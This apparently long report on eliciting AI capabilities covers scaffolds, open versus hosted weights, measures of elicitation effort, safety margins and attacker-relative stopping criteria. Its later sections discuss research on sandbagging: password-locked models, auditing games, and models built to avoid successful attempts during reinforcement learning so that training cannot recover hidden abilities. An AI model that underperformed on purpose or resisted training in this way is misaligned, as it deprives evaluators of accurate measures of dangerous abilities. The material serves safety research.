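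New methods may also start to arrive faster, because AI systems can now search for them. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and records of earlier scaffolds and writes new ones. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model sorts its failures into patterns and proposes changes to its scaffold, and the system keeps only the changes that pass its tests. Neither approach changes the weights of the model it is improving. If a newer model can write scaffolds for an older one, each new release could raise the scores of older models.

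### Open weights and hosted models

How much a later discovery matters depends on whether the developer still controls the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. If someone publishes a better scaffold, the developer can promptly retest the model with it, even if the law doesn't require a new assessment, and then add safeguards or restrict access. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before opening it to paying users, which left some time for problems to appear while few people had access.

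These options only help if the developer uses them. Somebody has to notice the new method, which an attacker may keep secret, and pay for the retest. Safeguards added later don't undo harm already done, and the developer has no control over a stolen copy of the weights.

Once people have downloaded a model's open weights, the developer cannot recall them, monitor their use or require anyone to run them with safeguards. Users can apply every later prompt, scaffold and fine-tuning method, and public work on the model can continue for years. In one ARC Prize (2026) contest, for example, teams worked to improve the performance of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on ARC-AGI-3. One of the prize-winning entries did best with all of its extra machinery switched off, so some of this effort leads nowhere. But users lose nothing from the failed attempts and can keep using any method that works.

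*LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long texts, shows that a scaffold can change the apparent gap between open and hosted models. Answering directly, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 9.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%. With its best scaffold, GLM-5.3 reached 42.5%, slightly more than the 40.5% that Sol got with a scaffold that suited it badly. Sol's best score was 68%, so it remained the stronger model. But judging GLM-5.3 by its direct answers would have greatly underestimated what users could do with it.

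A stopping criterion for a hosted model mainly has to hold until the next retest. For open weights, it would have to cover every method that people develop while the model is still worth using. A developer can add a safety margin for future improvements in elicitation, but nobody can undo the release if the margin proves too small.

### How much remains to be found

Researchers disagree about how large such improvements will be. Some expect large further gains from models that are already public. They argue that companies move on to the next model before they have properly studied the last one, and that people discovered much of what GPT-3 could do only after its release. On this view, the fact that nobody can name an ability that has been missed is weak evidence that there isn't one.

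Others think the easy gains are mostly gone. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, which rewards a model for using whatever abilities it has. A clever scaffold therefore adds less, and waiting six months for a better model may achieve more than years of work on the old one. Many of them make an exception for messy tasks whose results are hard to check, because training covers those less well.

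The older cases are weaker evidence for the first view than their large gains suggest. The largest gains started from very weak set-ups, in which the model could not reason before answering or saw only small parts of its results. Developers have since trained many models to reason at length without a special prompt, so an evaluator could no longer expect a gain of 61 points from asking for it. Published cases are also a biased sample, because a team that tries ten scaffolds and finds no improvement is less likely to publish.

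*LongHarness Bench* gives some support to the idea that gains shrink. Qwen3.8-27B gained 38.5 percentage points from its best scaffold and GLM-5.3 gained 33, while Sol gained only eight. However, Sol started at 60%, so it could gain at most 40 points. It gained a fifth of those, a slightly larger share of the possible gain than Gemini 3.8 Flash achieved by rising from 10% to 25%. No scaffold was best on every task. The one that gave Sol its highest average raised its score on one task from 44% to 100% but lowered it on another from 58% to 42%, so choosing a scaffold for each task would have produced a higher average.

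Naptime showed the opposite pattern, with the stronger models gaining most because the weaker ones could not use the tools well. Gains from better elicitation therefore do not reliably shrink as models improve.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are the hardest to explain on the second view, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are recent models that OpenAI had trained for agent work. But the gains came from restoring the conditions under which OpenAI trains and deploys its models. Training for agent work may well reduce how much outsiders can improve on the developer's own scaffold, while making the model score worse in an unfamiliar one. The gap would then be small for a developer testing its own model and large for an outside evaluator with a generic set-up.

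New models have often overtaken older models with better scaffolds. Land reports that models released after he submitted his system had already narrowed its lead, at a fraction of the cost. Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness was well above Sol's 38.3% with the improved settings five weeks earlier, although the two scores come from different sets of games. These results support waiting for a better model over building a better scaffold. They are less relevant to safety, because a model that crosses a dangerous threshold with a new scaffold is dangerous even if its successor is more capable.

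None of these comparisons measures what people can get from a model after several years of new methods, which is what matters most for open weights. Researchers could measure this by applying the best current scaffolds and fine-tuning methods to an open-weight model from two or three years ago and comparing the results with those evaluators reported at its release.

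## Comparing and adding up elicitation effort

An evaluator needs a measure of effort to judge whether one team tried harder than another, or how much more work would make a low score convincing. Reports describe effort in engineer-days, tokens, dollars, attempts, training examples or days of model access. For example, Palisade Research spent five weeks on its hacking scaffold, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5. Evaluators have no agreed way to convert one of these figures into another.

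### Two teams and the choice of unit

Suppose two teams test the same model on 100 tasks. Team A spends ten engineer-days on prompts and a scaffold, then gives the model 1 million tokens per task, split across ten attempts. Team B spends one engineer-day on a simple scaffold, then gives the model 50 million tokens per task, in a single attempt. An engineer-day costs $1,000.

| Unit | Team A | Team B | More effort |
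|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer-days | 10 | 1 | A |
| Attempts per task | 10 | 1 | A |
| Tokens per task | 1 million | 50 million | B |
| Total cost, tokens at $2 per million | $10,200 | $11,000 | B |
| Total cost, tokens at $1 per million | $10,100 | $6,000 | A |

Measuring effort in money covers both staff and computing, but the teams' ranking reverses when the price of tokens halves, even though neither team has done anything differently. Halving the number of tasks would also reverse it.

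Reports can also count the same unit differently. In its 2024 experiment with GPT-4 agents, METR counted the whole prompt again at every step. METR's example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy instead assumes the computer stores text it has already processed. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to its record, recounting the record at every step gives about 1.3 million tokens, while counting each token once gives 50,000.

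Engineer-days depend on the engineer, which may be one reason why a 17-hour agent tied with a 500-hour one in Palisade's first contest.

### What spending buys

Records of evaluation costs show that spending is only loosely related to results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of about $40,000, or just under $2 per run. But a $22,000 comparison by the evaluation project Exgentic found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent set-ups, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website.

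Higher spending doesn't reliably produce higher scores either. The article reports that on one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%. Those agents used different models, but *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional tasks, describes a similar result for a single model. The model's cost differed substantially between scaffolds even when its success rates were close.

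A minimum budget would therefore be a poor stopping criterion. With a 33-fold spread in cost per run, one team might spend $10,000 on about 3,300 runs at $3 each, and another might spend it on about 100 runs at $99 each. Both would meet the requirement, but the team with the wasteful scaffold would have done far less testing.

Some spending also goes toward making results more precise, which does not help evaluators find better methods. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same set-up could differ even on whether the agent met a task's minimum standard, so evaluators have good reason to repeat their tests. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000 without testing any new prompts.

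A July 2026 METR note on measures of ability handles expenditure more clearly by treating an agent's score as a function s(x), where x is the money, tokens or time spent. Evaluators can then report the score at a fixed expenditure, the score where the curve levels off, or the expenditure needed to reach a fixed score.

These measures can rank set-ups differently. Suppose a model scores 40% at $10 per task and 42% at $100 with one scaffold, but 25% and 60% with another. The first scaffold scores higher at $10, but it would be the wrong one to rely on in a safety test if an attacker could spend $100. Reporting the score at the plateau would avoid having to choose a budget, but METR points out that this measure is undefined if the curve never levels off, as AISI found with several of its benchmarks.

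METR adds that x should ideally include all costs, such as running experiments, and not only the agent's compute. This raises the question of how to count the work of developing an elicitation method. With tokens at $2 per million, team A's scaffold costs $10,000 to develop and $2 per task to run, while team B's costs $1,000 and $100 per task. Team B's method is cheaper in total for up to 91 tasks, and team A's is cheaper after that. If team A publishes its scaffold, anyone else can use it for $2 per task, so the ten engineer-days spent developing it are a poor measure of how hard it would be for an outsider to get the same result.

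### Converting gains into training compute

Another approach is to measure what the effort achieved. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called compute-equivalent gain. It is the number of times more training compute a developer would have needed to match the improvement that a technique gives. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then:

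compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their examples is a technique for choosing the best of many answers to a mathematics problem. Researchers trained a second model to check every step of each answer instead of only the final result, which raised the score by about 8 percentage points. With the older kind of checking, a model with roughly 200 times as much training compute scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller model. If each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points, the conversion is:

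200^(8/20) ≈ 8

So better checking raised the score about as much as eight times more training compute would have. This estimate depends heavily on the 20-point difference between the two models. If the larger model had scored only 10 points higher, the same 8-point improvement would have been equivalent to 200^(8/10), or about 69, times more compute. A technique therefore looks more powerful on tasks where extra training helps less.

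Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to techniques from papers published between 2020 and 2023. Most had a gain above 5 and some above 20, and the fine-tuning they required typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. These figures are mainly of historical interest because they describe models such as GPT-3, and developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into training.

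Davidson and colleagues took the survey's data from the papers that introduced the techniques, rather than running experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers had reasons to choose tests on which their methods did well. In many comparisons, the models' training had used compute inefficiently, which distorts the conversion.

The gains also varied greatly by task. Fine-tuning a model on cleaned scientific text had an estimated gain of 5 on GSM8K's school-level word problems and 1,700 on a harder mathematics benchmark. When the model also generated many answers and the most common one was used, the estimates rose to 6 and 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and suspected that their assumption about how scores rise with compute was wrong.

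Step-by-step prompting had a gain of about 9 or more on several tests with Google's PaLM models. With another model family, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the calculation gave 0.05, which is meaningless because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one.

For many scaffolds, C′ does not exist, because a model that can only write text can't run commands on a computer, however much training it has had. This is a serious gap for safety tests, since many dangerous tasks require an agent that can act.

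### Adding techniques together

Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining a technique that has a gain of 5 with one that has a gain of 10 would usually give a gain much lower than 50, the product of the two, because techniques that help with the same task tend to overlap. They had too little data to check this.

One series they reproduce shows why it is hard to judge a combination of techniques from its parts. The developers of AlphaCode, a programming system, added six techniques in turn to one model. Its success rate began at 6.7% and then went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Some of the small changes may be noise. But a team that stopped after three techniques would have gained only 0.1 points and might reasonably have concluded that further work was pointless, even though the fourth technique produced the largest increase in the series.

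Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to add up the gains from five categories of technique. They ranked the categories from the largest gain, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and reduced the contribution of each later one with a constant M:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

If M is 1, the gains multiply in full, and if M is 0, only the largest counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 and called the choice arbitrary. Their final estimates for the five categories were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. With these estimates, the formula gives a total gain of about 45,000 if M is 0.6, about 1,200 if M is 0.3, and about 2.4 million if M is 0.8. They considered all three values defensible, so the evidence on how techniques combine was too weak to narrow the total to within a factor of a thousand.

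On a question-answering benchmark, two agent methods had separate gains of about 4 and 400. Surprisingly, their combined gain was about 1,850, slightly more than the 1,600 expected from multiplying the two. The evidence is limited and the estimates are rough, but they are a reason not to assume that returns always diminish.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

Few researchers have compared the gains from a developer's own work on a model with the gains from an outside team's. METR did so in its 2024 experiment, which used 195 tasks from 12 families. Questions and reasoning problems made up 61% of the score, programming and computer systems 36%, cybersecurity 2%, and AI research 1%.

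METR built six agents. The first three used the same basic scaffold with successive versions of GPT-4: the model before OpenAI's further training, the initial release of March 2023 and the June 2023 update. The other three used the June model with increasingly complex scaffolds. METR first switched to OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calling, then added tools for browsing, vision, file editing and structured reasoning. The final agent added the selection step, which relied on 8,947 human ratings.

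OpenAI's post-training accounted for 26 percentage points of the improvement and METR's own work for 8. The gain from post-training was comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. The gain from METR's work was not statistically significant, because the scores before and after it each had a 95% margin of plus or minus six points. If the two scores are treated as independent, METR's gain was roughly between zero and about 16 points.

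An evaluator could stop fairly early and add a small margin if outside effort generally produced such modest gains, but the experiment doesn't show how much either side gained for a given amount of effort. METR did not know how much effort OpenAI's post-training had taken, and its own work consisted of staff time, human ratings and a final agent that used about twice as many tokens per step.

METR called the results inconclusive because its estimates could be too high or too low. They might be too high because METR chose tasks that were likely to show differences between these agents. For some task families, it kept the tasks only after another GPT-4 agent had succeeded on at least one of them. METR also spent little time on the raw model's prompt, which probably inflated the estimated gain from OpenAI's training.

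The estimates might be too low because OpenAI had probably already optimised the model for ordinary tasks like these, so dangerous tasks may have had more room for improvement. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. The experiment is therefore useful evidence of what one outside team achieved in 2024, but a weak basis for estimating how much a better-equipped team could improve a current model.

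### Margins for later improvements

Since nobody can do all future elicitation in advance, evaluators can add a safety margin to the score. The simplest way is to lower the score that triggers concern. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

METR's example protocol instead adjusts the result. METR designed it for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. Evaluators sort tasks into levels, where level 0 tasks take a person one to four minutes and each later level takes four times as long. They add up the model's average success rates at all levels to get a total L, then convert it into a horizon in hours:

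H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model has success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero after that, which gives an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. (METR's later time-horizon estimates use a different method.) The evaluators raise this figure to allow for further training or some number of months of elicitation, then compare the result with a danger threshold. METR suggested its GPT-4 experiment as a rough guide to the size of the adjustment, but the results are in percentage points on easier tasks, so evaluators would first have to convert them into levels.

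To estimate later improvements, an evaluator might use the forecast by Lifland and colleagues. They estimated that new techniques bring a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 times per year, but raising M from 0.3 to 0.8 changed the estimate from about 4 to about 40. Suppose the model in METR's example has a danger threshold of 8 hours, and each tenfold gain in compute raises L by 0.8, a figure invented for this illustration.

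| Assumed gain per year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.3 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 10 times | 5.2 hours | 16 hours |
| 40 times | 10 hours | 59 hours |

With the same test result, the model stays below the threshold for two years under the lowest forecast but crosses it within one year under the highest. The uncertainty also compounds, from a threefold range after one year to a ninefold range after two. An error in converting compute to levels has a similar effect. If a tenfold gain adds 1.2 to L instead of 0.8, the middle forecast for the first year rises from 5.2 to 9 hours and crosses the threshold. The margin is therefore no more reliable than the least reliable conversion used to calculate it.

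Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take their forecast too seriously. They expected diminishing returns over time, since it would be practically impossible for new techniques to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. There must therefore be a ceiling, but they could not say how far above the current score it lies. They came to see serious flaws in compute-equivalent gain and tentatively recommended that future work mostly track raw performance.

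METR avoided the conversion problem with one very conservative bound. It judged that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a further fourfold increase in training compute. That bound probably helps little with today's leading models, which score well above an hour on METR's newer measure. Redwood Research suggests that developers combine forecasts with monitoring, because they probably can't assemble a test team that stands in for the entire machine-learning research community. Monitoring would at least let developers correct a bad forecast, if they could still add safeguards to the model.

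### What a report would have to disclose

Published results often leave out what a reader would need to compare two efforts. The article on evaluation costs complains that leaderboards hide the scaffold, the prompt and the random seed, and recommends that evaluators share full results in a common format. For elicitation, a usable record would include:

- the exact model version, the dates of access, and whether the team could fine-tune the model or switch off its safeguards
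- every method the team tried, including those that failed, with the score after each one
- the engineer-days spent on each method and the relevant experience of the staff
- the number and source of any training examples or human ratings
- the token limit, the tokens used and how the team counted them, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among answers
- the total cost, with staff, computing and experiments listed separately and token prices given for a stated date
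- the completion rate and the variation between repeated runs
- any safety margin, with the conversions and forecasts behind it.

Such records would make some comparisons easy. If team B had tried everything team A tried, with at least as many attempts and tokens for each method, its search would be larger no matter how a reader weighed the different units against each other. The two invented teams are harder to compare, because a reader would have to decide whether nine extra engineer-days are worth 49 million extra tokens per task. But if team A also released its scaffold, someone could run it with team B's token budget. This would cost about $10,000 for the 100 tasks at $2 per million tokens, and would show directly whether either team had stopped too soon.

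## Tests on models with a deliberately hidden ability

Even a team that records its effort carefully can't tell how much of a model's ability it has missed, because nobody knows the model's best possible score. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do well on certain tasks only when the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. They use the model's score with the password as the target.

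The usual measure of success is the share of the hidden performance that comes back:

recovery = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, and elicitation raises the score without the password to 56%, then elicitation has recovered 36 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 90%. Tests like this on enough models can estimate how often a method finds an ability that is there.

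Much of this research is about sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test either deliberately or because its developer designed it to. But Greenblatt and colleagues, who introduced password-locked models in 2024, call any ability hidden if some prompt would bring it out but the evaluator doesn't know which one. A locked model can therefore also stand in for an ordinary model whose best prompt nobody has found.

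If fine-tuning on a few good examples reliably brings out whatever a model can do, elicitation doesn't have to be open-ended. Evaluators could fine-tune the model, record its score and stop, instead of continuing to search for better prompts.

### Recovery from a few good examples

Greenblatt and colleagues hid small open-weight models' abilities on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on good demonstrations, such as GPT-4's solutions. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorize.

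Training on one category of mathematics problems also restored performance on the others, and training sometimes unlocked abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. Training on a type of task where they had hidden nothing was much less effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below the score it reached with the password, however many demonstrations it was given. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

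Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations may not recover all of a hidden ability. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, a model fine-tuned on reference explanations still scored far below its score with the password. The gap closed when the researchers instead used examples of the answers they had trained the model to give with the password. An evaluator of an ordinary model cannot get such examples and, without a password score for comparison, would not know that the gap existed.

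Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, but it does not need demonstrations. It recovered most of the performance on code and code explanations but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

### Sixteen prompts and one demonstration

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities, including steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarizes the results: prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but steering failed, and on code generation only fine-tuning worked.

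In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. One of these, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and the other, Oak, only on hacking challenges from InterCode-CTF. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It relied mostly on reading transcripts and prompting, with worked examples and sixteen other prompts. It judged only one of the five models correctly, and said it would deploy only Cedar.

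Prompting was misleading in both directions. Cedar improved less than some ordinary models, and ordinary models sometimes improved with prompts that should have been irrelevant, including Bible verses. An evaluator who only wanted Cedar's best score might have concluded from the disappointing results of sixteen prompts that the model was close to its limit.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each type of task, it trained a model repeatedly on one transcript of a Claude Opus model solving an example, and kept the version that scored highest. This always raised Cedar's score above what it reached with its password. The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking, but the researchers tried it after the game, and training on one demonstration raised the score by about 35 percentage points.

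The blue team still judged only two models correctly, partly because some ordinary models also improved with training. This makes sandbagging harder to detect, but it matters much less for measuring ability, since an evaluator can use the higher score whatever caused the lower one. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the tested task for now rather than rely on detection.

Other kinds of training worked less well. Training the models not to refuse requests had recovered hidden abilities in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, but here it raised none of the models' scores and lowered most of them.

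Training on a different task raised Cedar's hacking score but not Oak's. A single demonstration from a set of hard science questions raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points. A demonstration from a set of reasoning tasks raised Oak's score on those tasks by 7 points but left its hacking score unchanged. An evaluator without a hacking demonstration would have missed the one ability hidden in Oak.

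### Methods that later studies reassessed

About a year after the verdict against steering, Le and colleagues contradicted it using a different variant. Their method measures a feature of the model's internal activity when it answers honestly, then sets that feature to the same value when the model underperforms. On eleven locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On three of the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

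In one model that Le and colleagues examined closely, the score stayed low as they moved the feature from its underperforming value towards its honest one, then rose sharply about 60% of the way there. This partly explains why earlier steering failed. It also matters for any stopping rule, because an evaluator who increased the steering gradually and stopped because the score wasn't rising would have stopped too early.

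The new method needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, which the researchers could get because they had the password. It failed on models with a different safeguard, which redirects the model's internal activity at every step.

Noise injection has also lost support as a method. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that randomly changing a sandbagging model's weights could raise its score, and called this a reliable signal. Taylor and colleagues found the effect weak and inconsistent, and Le and colleagues found that the method failed on all eleven of their models. A method that works on one set of locked models may therefore not work on another.

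Reinforcement learning has also had difficulty, because it depends on the model sometimes doing well, by chance or by choice. If a model succeeds in only one of every 10,000 attempts, a training run with 8,000 attempts has about a 55% chance of including any successes, and one success provides very little to learn from.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built models that avoided making successful attempts during training. Reinforcement learning failed to recover the hidden abilities on biosecurity and AI research tasks, although the models still did well on related tasks. The researchers also found that current leading models can reason explicitly about holding back in this way if they know enough about their training, but this does not show that those models could resist training.

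Fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly recovered the abilities that reinforcement learning had missed. So fine-tuning has the best record of any method in these studies, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted approach.

### When fine-tuning should be enough

There is also a theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to work. According to Redwood Research, a model that sandbags has to follow some reasoning that leads it to do badly. If dropping that reasoning improves the model's results in training, training will probably remove it. A few examples may be enough, because "do not underperform" is a simple rule to learn. The same argument covers other causes of underperformance, such as a habit of refusing, but it depends on several conditions.

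The training tasks must resemble the tested ones closely enough that a model that underperforms on the test also underperforms in training. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to the test. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, and training on the other tasks may not have corrected the problem. Oak is a real example of such a narrow gap surviving.

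Even identical tasks may not be enough because, as Redwood Research points out, a model may be able to tell its own writing from a demonstration someone else wrote. It could then do well while learning from demonstrations but badly when it writes the whole answer itself. One possible remedy is to insert human passages into the model's text at irregular points, so that it can't predict who will write the next word.

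Training must also penalize underperformance. It does not do so if the grader cannot tell the model's best work from mediocre work, or if the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do. People can partly compensate by spending a week on a demonstration that a model would produce in five minutes, but this stops working once the model can do things that no person can recognize as good.

A model may also need to approach a task differently from a person. Redwood Research reports that AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Even a good human demonstration could lower an agent's score if the agent learned to copy the experts instead of keeping its own habits.

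*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* found a similar problem when one model learned from another. The researchers told gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to fail mathematics problems and tried to recover its ability by training it on other tasks. In one experiment, they kept the model's own reasoning but trained it to give a different model's answers to programming problems.

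This made the model's mathematics worse even when it was trying to do well, because the solution in its answer often differed from the one planned in its reasoning. Removing the conflicting examples largely prevented the damage, but evaluators could not do that if they couldn't read the model's reasoning.

Training with the reasoning left blank did better and recovered much of the hidden ability. It worked because it made the model worse at following instructions in general, including the instruction to fail, so it would not help with a model that underperforms without being told to. Someone who looked only at the recovery rate would have concluded that the method overcame sandbagging.

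### Revealing an ability or teaching one

A high score after fine-tuning may mean that the training taught the model something new instead of revealing an ability it already had. Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate the difference with prompts. A model that translates French words when told to act as a professional translator already had the ability, but if the prompt has to include a French–English dictionary, the ability comes from the prompt. By the same reasoning, one demonstration probably reveals a broad ability, while a million examples may well teach it. Nobody has established how many examples it takes for training to start teaching the ability.

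One demonstration can be enough to teach a narrow skill. In the auditing game, most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after training on a single game. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves it had seen. A model that had learned only those moves would probably lose to an opponent that played differently.

Oak's hacking score is harder to interpret. Its password raised the score by 13 points and one demonstration raised it by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270%. The demonstration may have taught Oak something, or the password may never have brought out everything Oak could do. Keeping the best-scoring version may also have inflated the gain. Because the password score is a lower bound on C_t(m), even these experiments can only show whether elicitation reached a known level, which may be below the model's limit.

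Models without a deliberately hidden ability also improved. One gained 10 points on the hard science questions after a single demonstration. It may have learned a useful format, or earlier tests may not have elicited its full ability.

Evaluators might train a model on tasks that differ from the test to avoid teaching it the tested ability, but the more the tasks differ, the more likely a hidden ability is to stay hidden. For example, a demonstration of the tested task raised Oak's score more than the password did, while a demonstration of another task did not raise it.

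For a stopping criterion, teaching is the less serious mistake. A low score is more convincing if it persists after good training, because the training has neither revealed nor taught enough to take the model over the threshold. Teaching is a problem mainly when the score is high, because a developer may add safeguards against something that users could not do with prompts alone. Training can also damage a model, so evaluators should use the higher of its scores before and after training.

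### Planted and natural abilities

A planted ability may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to be good at the tasks and then hid that skill, so it may have been easier to elicit than one that a model picked up incidentally. A model that underperforms only when the prompt lacks a password may also be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for many reasons in different situations.

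They tested part of this concern by locking some very small models from the start of training instead of afterwards. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but the total was still small. That is mildly reassuring, although the models only had to apply simple functions to short strings of numbers.

Redwood Research argues that success on several different kinds of planted ability would be fairly strong evidence, since under the theory, fine-tuning should work whatever the cause of the underperformance. But researchers can plant only abilities they already know how to bring out, so nobody could build a test with a known answer for an ability that no current method could reach.

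These tests also use few models. Taylor and colleagues had ten across a trial game and the final game, and say they cannot give statistical guarantees. In the study by Le and colleagues, fine-tuning did about as well as their steering method on all eleven locked models. By the formula that gave 4.9% for sixty failures in a row, eleven successes out of eleven are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 24% on similar models.

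At that rate, an evaluator who first put the chance that a model could pass a threshold at 50% would still put it at about 19% after a low score. The calculation treats the eleven models as independent, although the researchers locked them all in much the same way. No comparable count exists for natural abilities.

### What evaluators could claim after fine-tuning

These studies support the claim that a better prompt probably won't raise a model's score much once evaluators have fine-tuned it on correct demonstrations that it can imitate and tested it on new tasks of the same kind. Evaluators can reasonably stop searching for prompts at that point. The claim is strongest for tasks such as standard hacking exercises, where worked solutions exist and a program can check the answer.

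It is much weaker for open-ended research, where Taylor and colleagues think ideal demonstrations may be impossible to produce. Evaluators could use reinforcement learning instead if they can judge the results, but if the score stayed flat, they wouldn't know whether the model lacked the ability or never tried the right approach. Outside evaluators who have only an ordinary user's access can't train the model, so they may not be able to make the claim at all.

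Fine-tuning also doesn't replace tools or scaffolds. Greenblatt and colleagues designed their locked models to test only for abilities that a prompt could bring out, and they warn that the results may be weak evidence of what a model could do with tools. For example, training GPT-4 Turbo on written answers would not have given it the debugger that Naptime provided.

If fine-tuning makes the choice of sentences in the prompt irrelevant, the 393,216 methods counted earlier reduce to 384 combinations of tools, scaffolds and token budgets. An evaluator might be able to train and test the model in each of them, but the list would grow as soon as someone wrote another scaffold.

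## Company frameworks that match elicitation to a likely attacker

Evaluators don't have to cover every combination of tools, scaffolds and budgets if the attacker they are worried about couldn't use most of them. For example, a small criminal group that reaches a model only through a website can't change the model's weights. To rule out misuse by that group, evaluators need to get at least as much out of the model as the group could, and can then stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both include versions of this relative criterion in their safety frameworks, which set out how they test for dangerous abilities and respond to them.

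METR's exit condition depends on why a model fails, whereas the relative criterion depends on who would be using it. Let A_t be the methods in E_t that the attacker could realistically use on date t. The most the attacker could get from model m is then:

C_t(m, A) = the maximum of S(m, e) over all e in A_t

The team has done enough once its own best score is at least C_t(m, A), the best score the attacker could get. It doesn't have to try the attacker's methods. This is a much easier target than C_t(m), the best score anyone could get. But the team can't observe C_t(m, A) either, so it has to argue that it is stronger than the attacker.

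### A hundred contractors

In its argument for bounding adversaries, Redwood Research separates two uses of elicitation. The first is to set an upper bound on what a person could do with a model through prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding. The second is to bound what the model might do if something in ordinary use triggered dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing. The relative criterion covers only misuse by people, which Redwood considers the easier of the two to assess.

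Redwood's example is a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, made up of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists shouldn't be able to either.

The comparison depends on time as well as headcount. A hundred contractors working for four weeks provide 400 person-weeks of effort, while twenty terrorists working for a year provide 1,040. The terrorists would duplicate much of each other's work, so the contractors might still do better, but the developer would have to argue that. The contractors also have to outdo the luckiest attacker, not the average one. If each of 1,000 attackers independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a working method, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

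New public methods don't necessarily put the team behind, because if hobbyists release a better scaffold, the contractors can download it just as the terrorists can. The problem begins when the contractors stop work, since they can't try anything published later.

Redwood limits its argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, because a test team probably can't match what the whole machine-learning research community will develop over time. For example, a developer that released a model's weights in 2023 could not have tested it with the training methods that later taught models to reason at length.

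Redwood's solution is to divide a changing deployment into short periods in which little changes and repeat the elicitation in each one. The test team then only has to match what attackers can do before the next test. This works if the weights stay on secure servers, because the developer can still respond when a retest finds a dangerous ability.

### What developers have committed to

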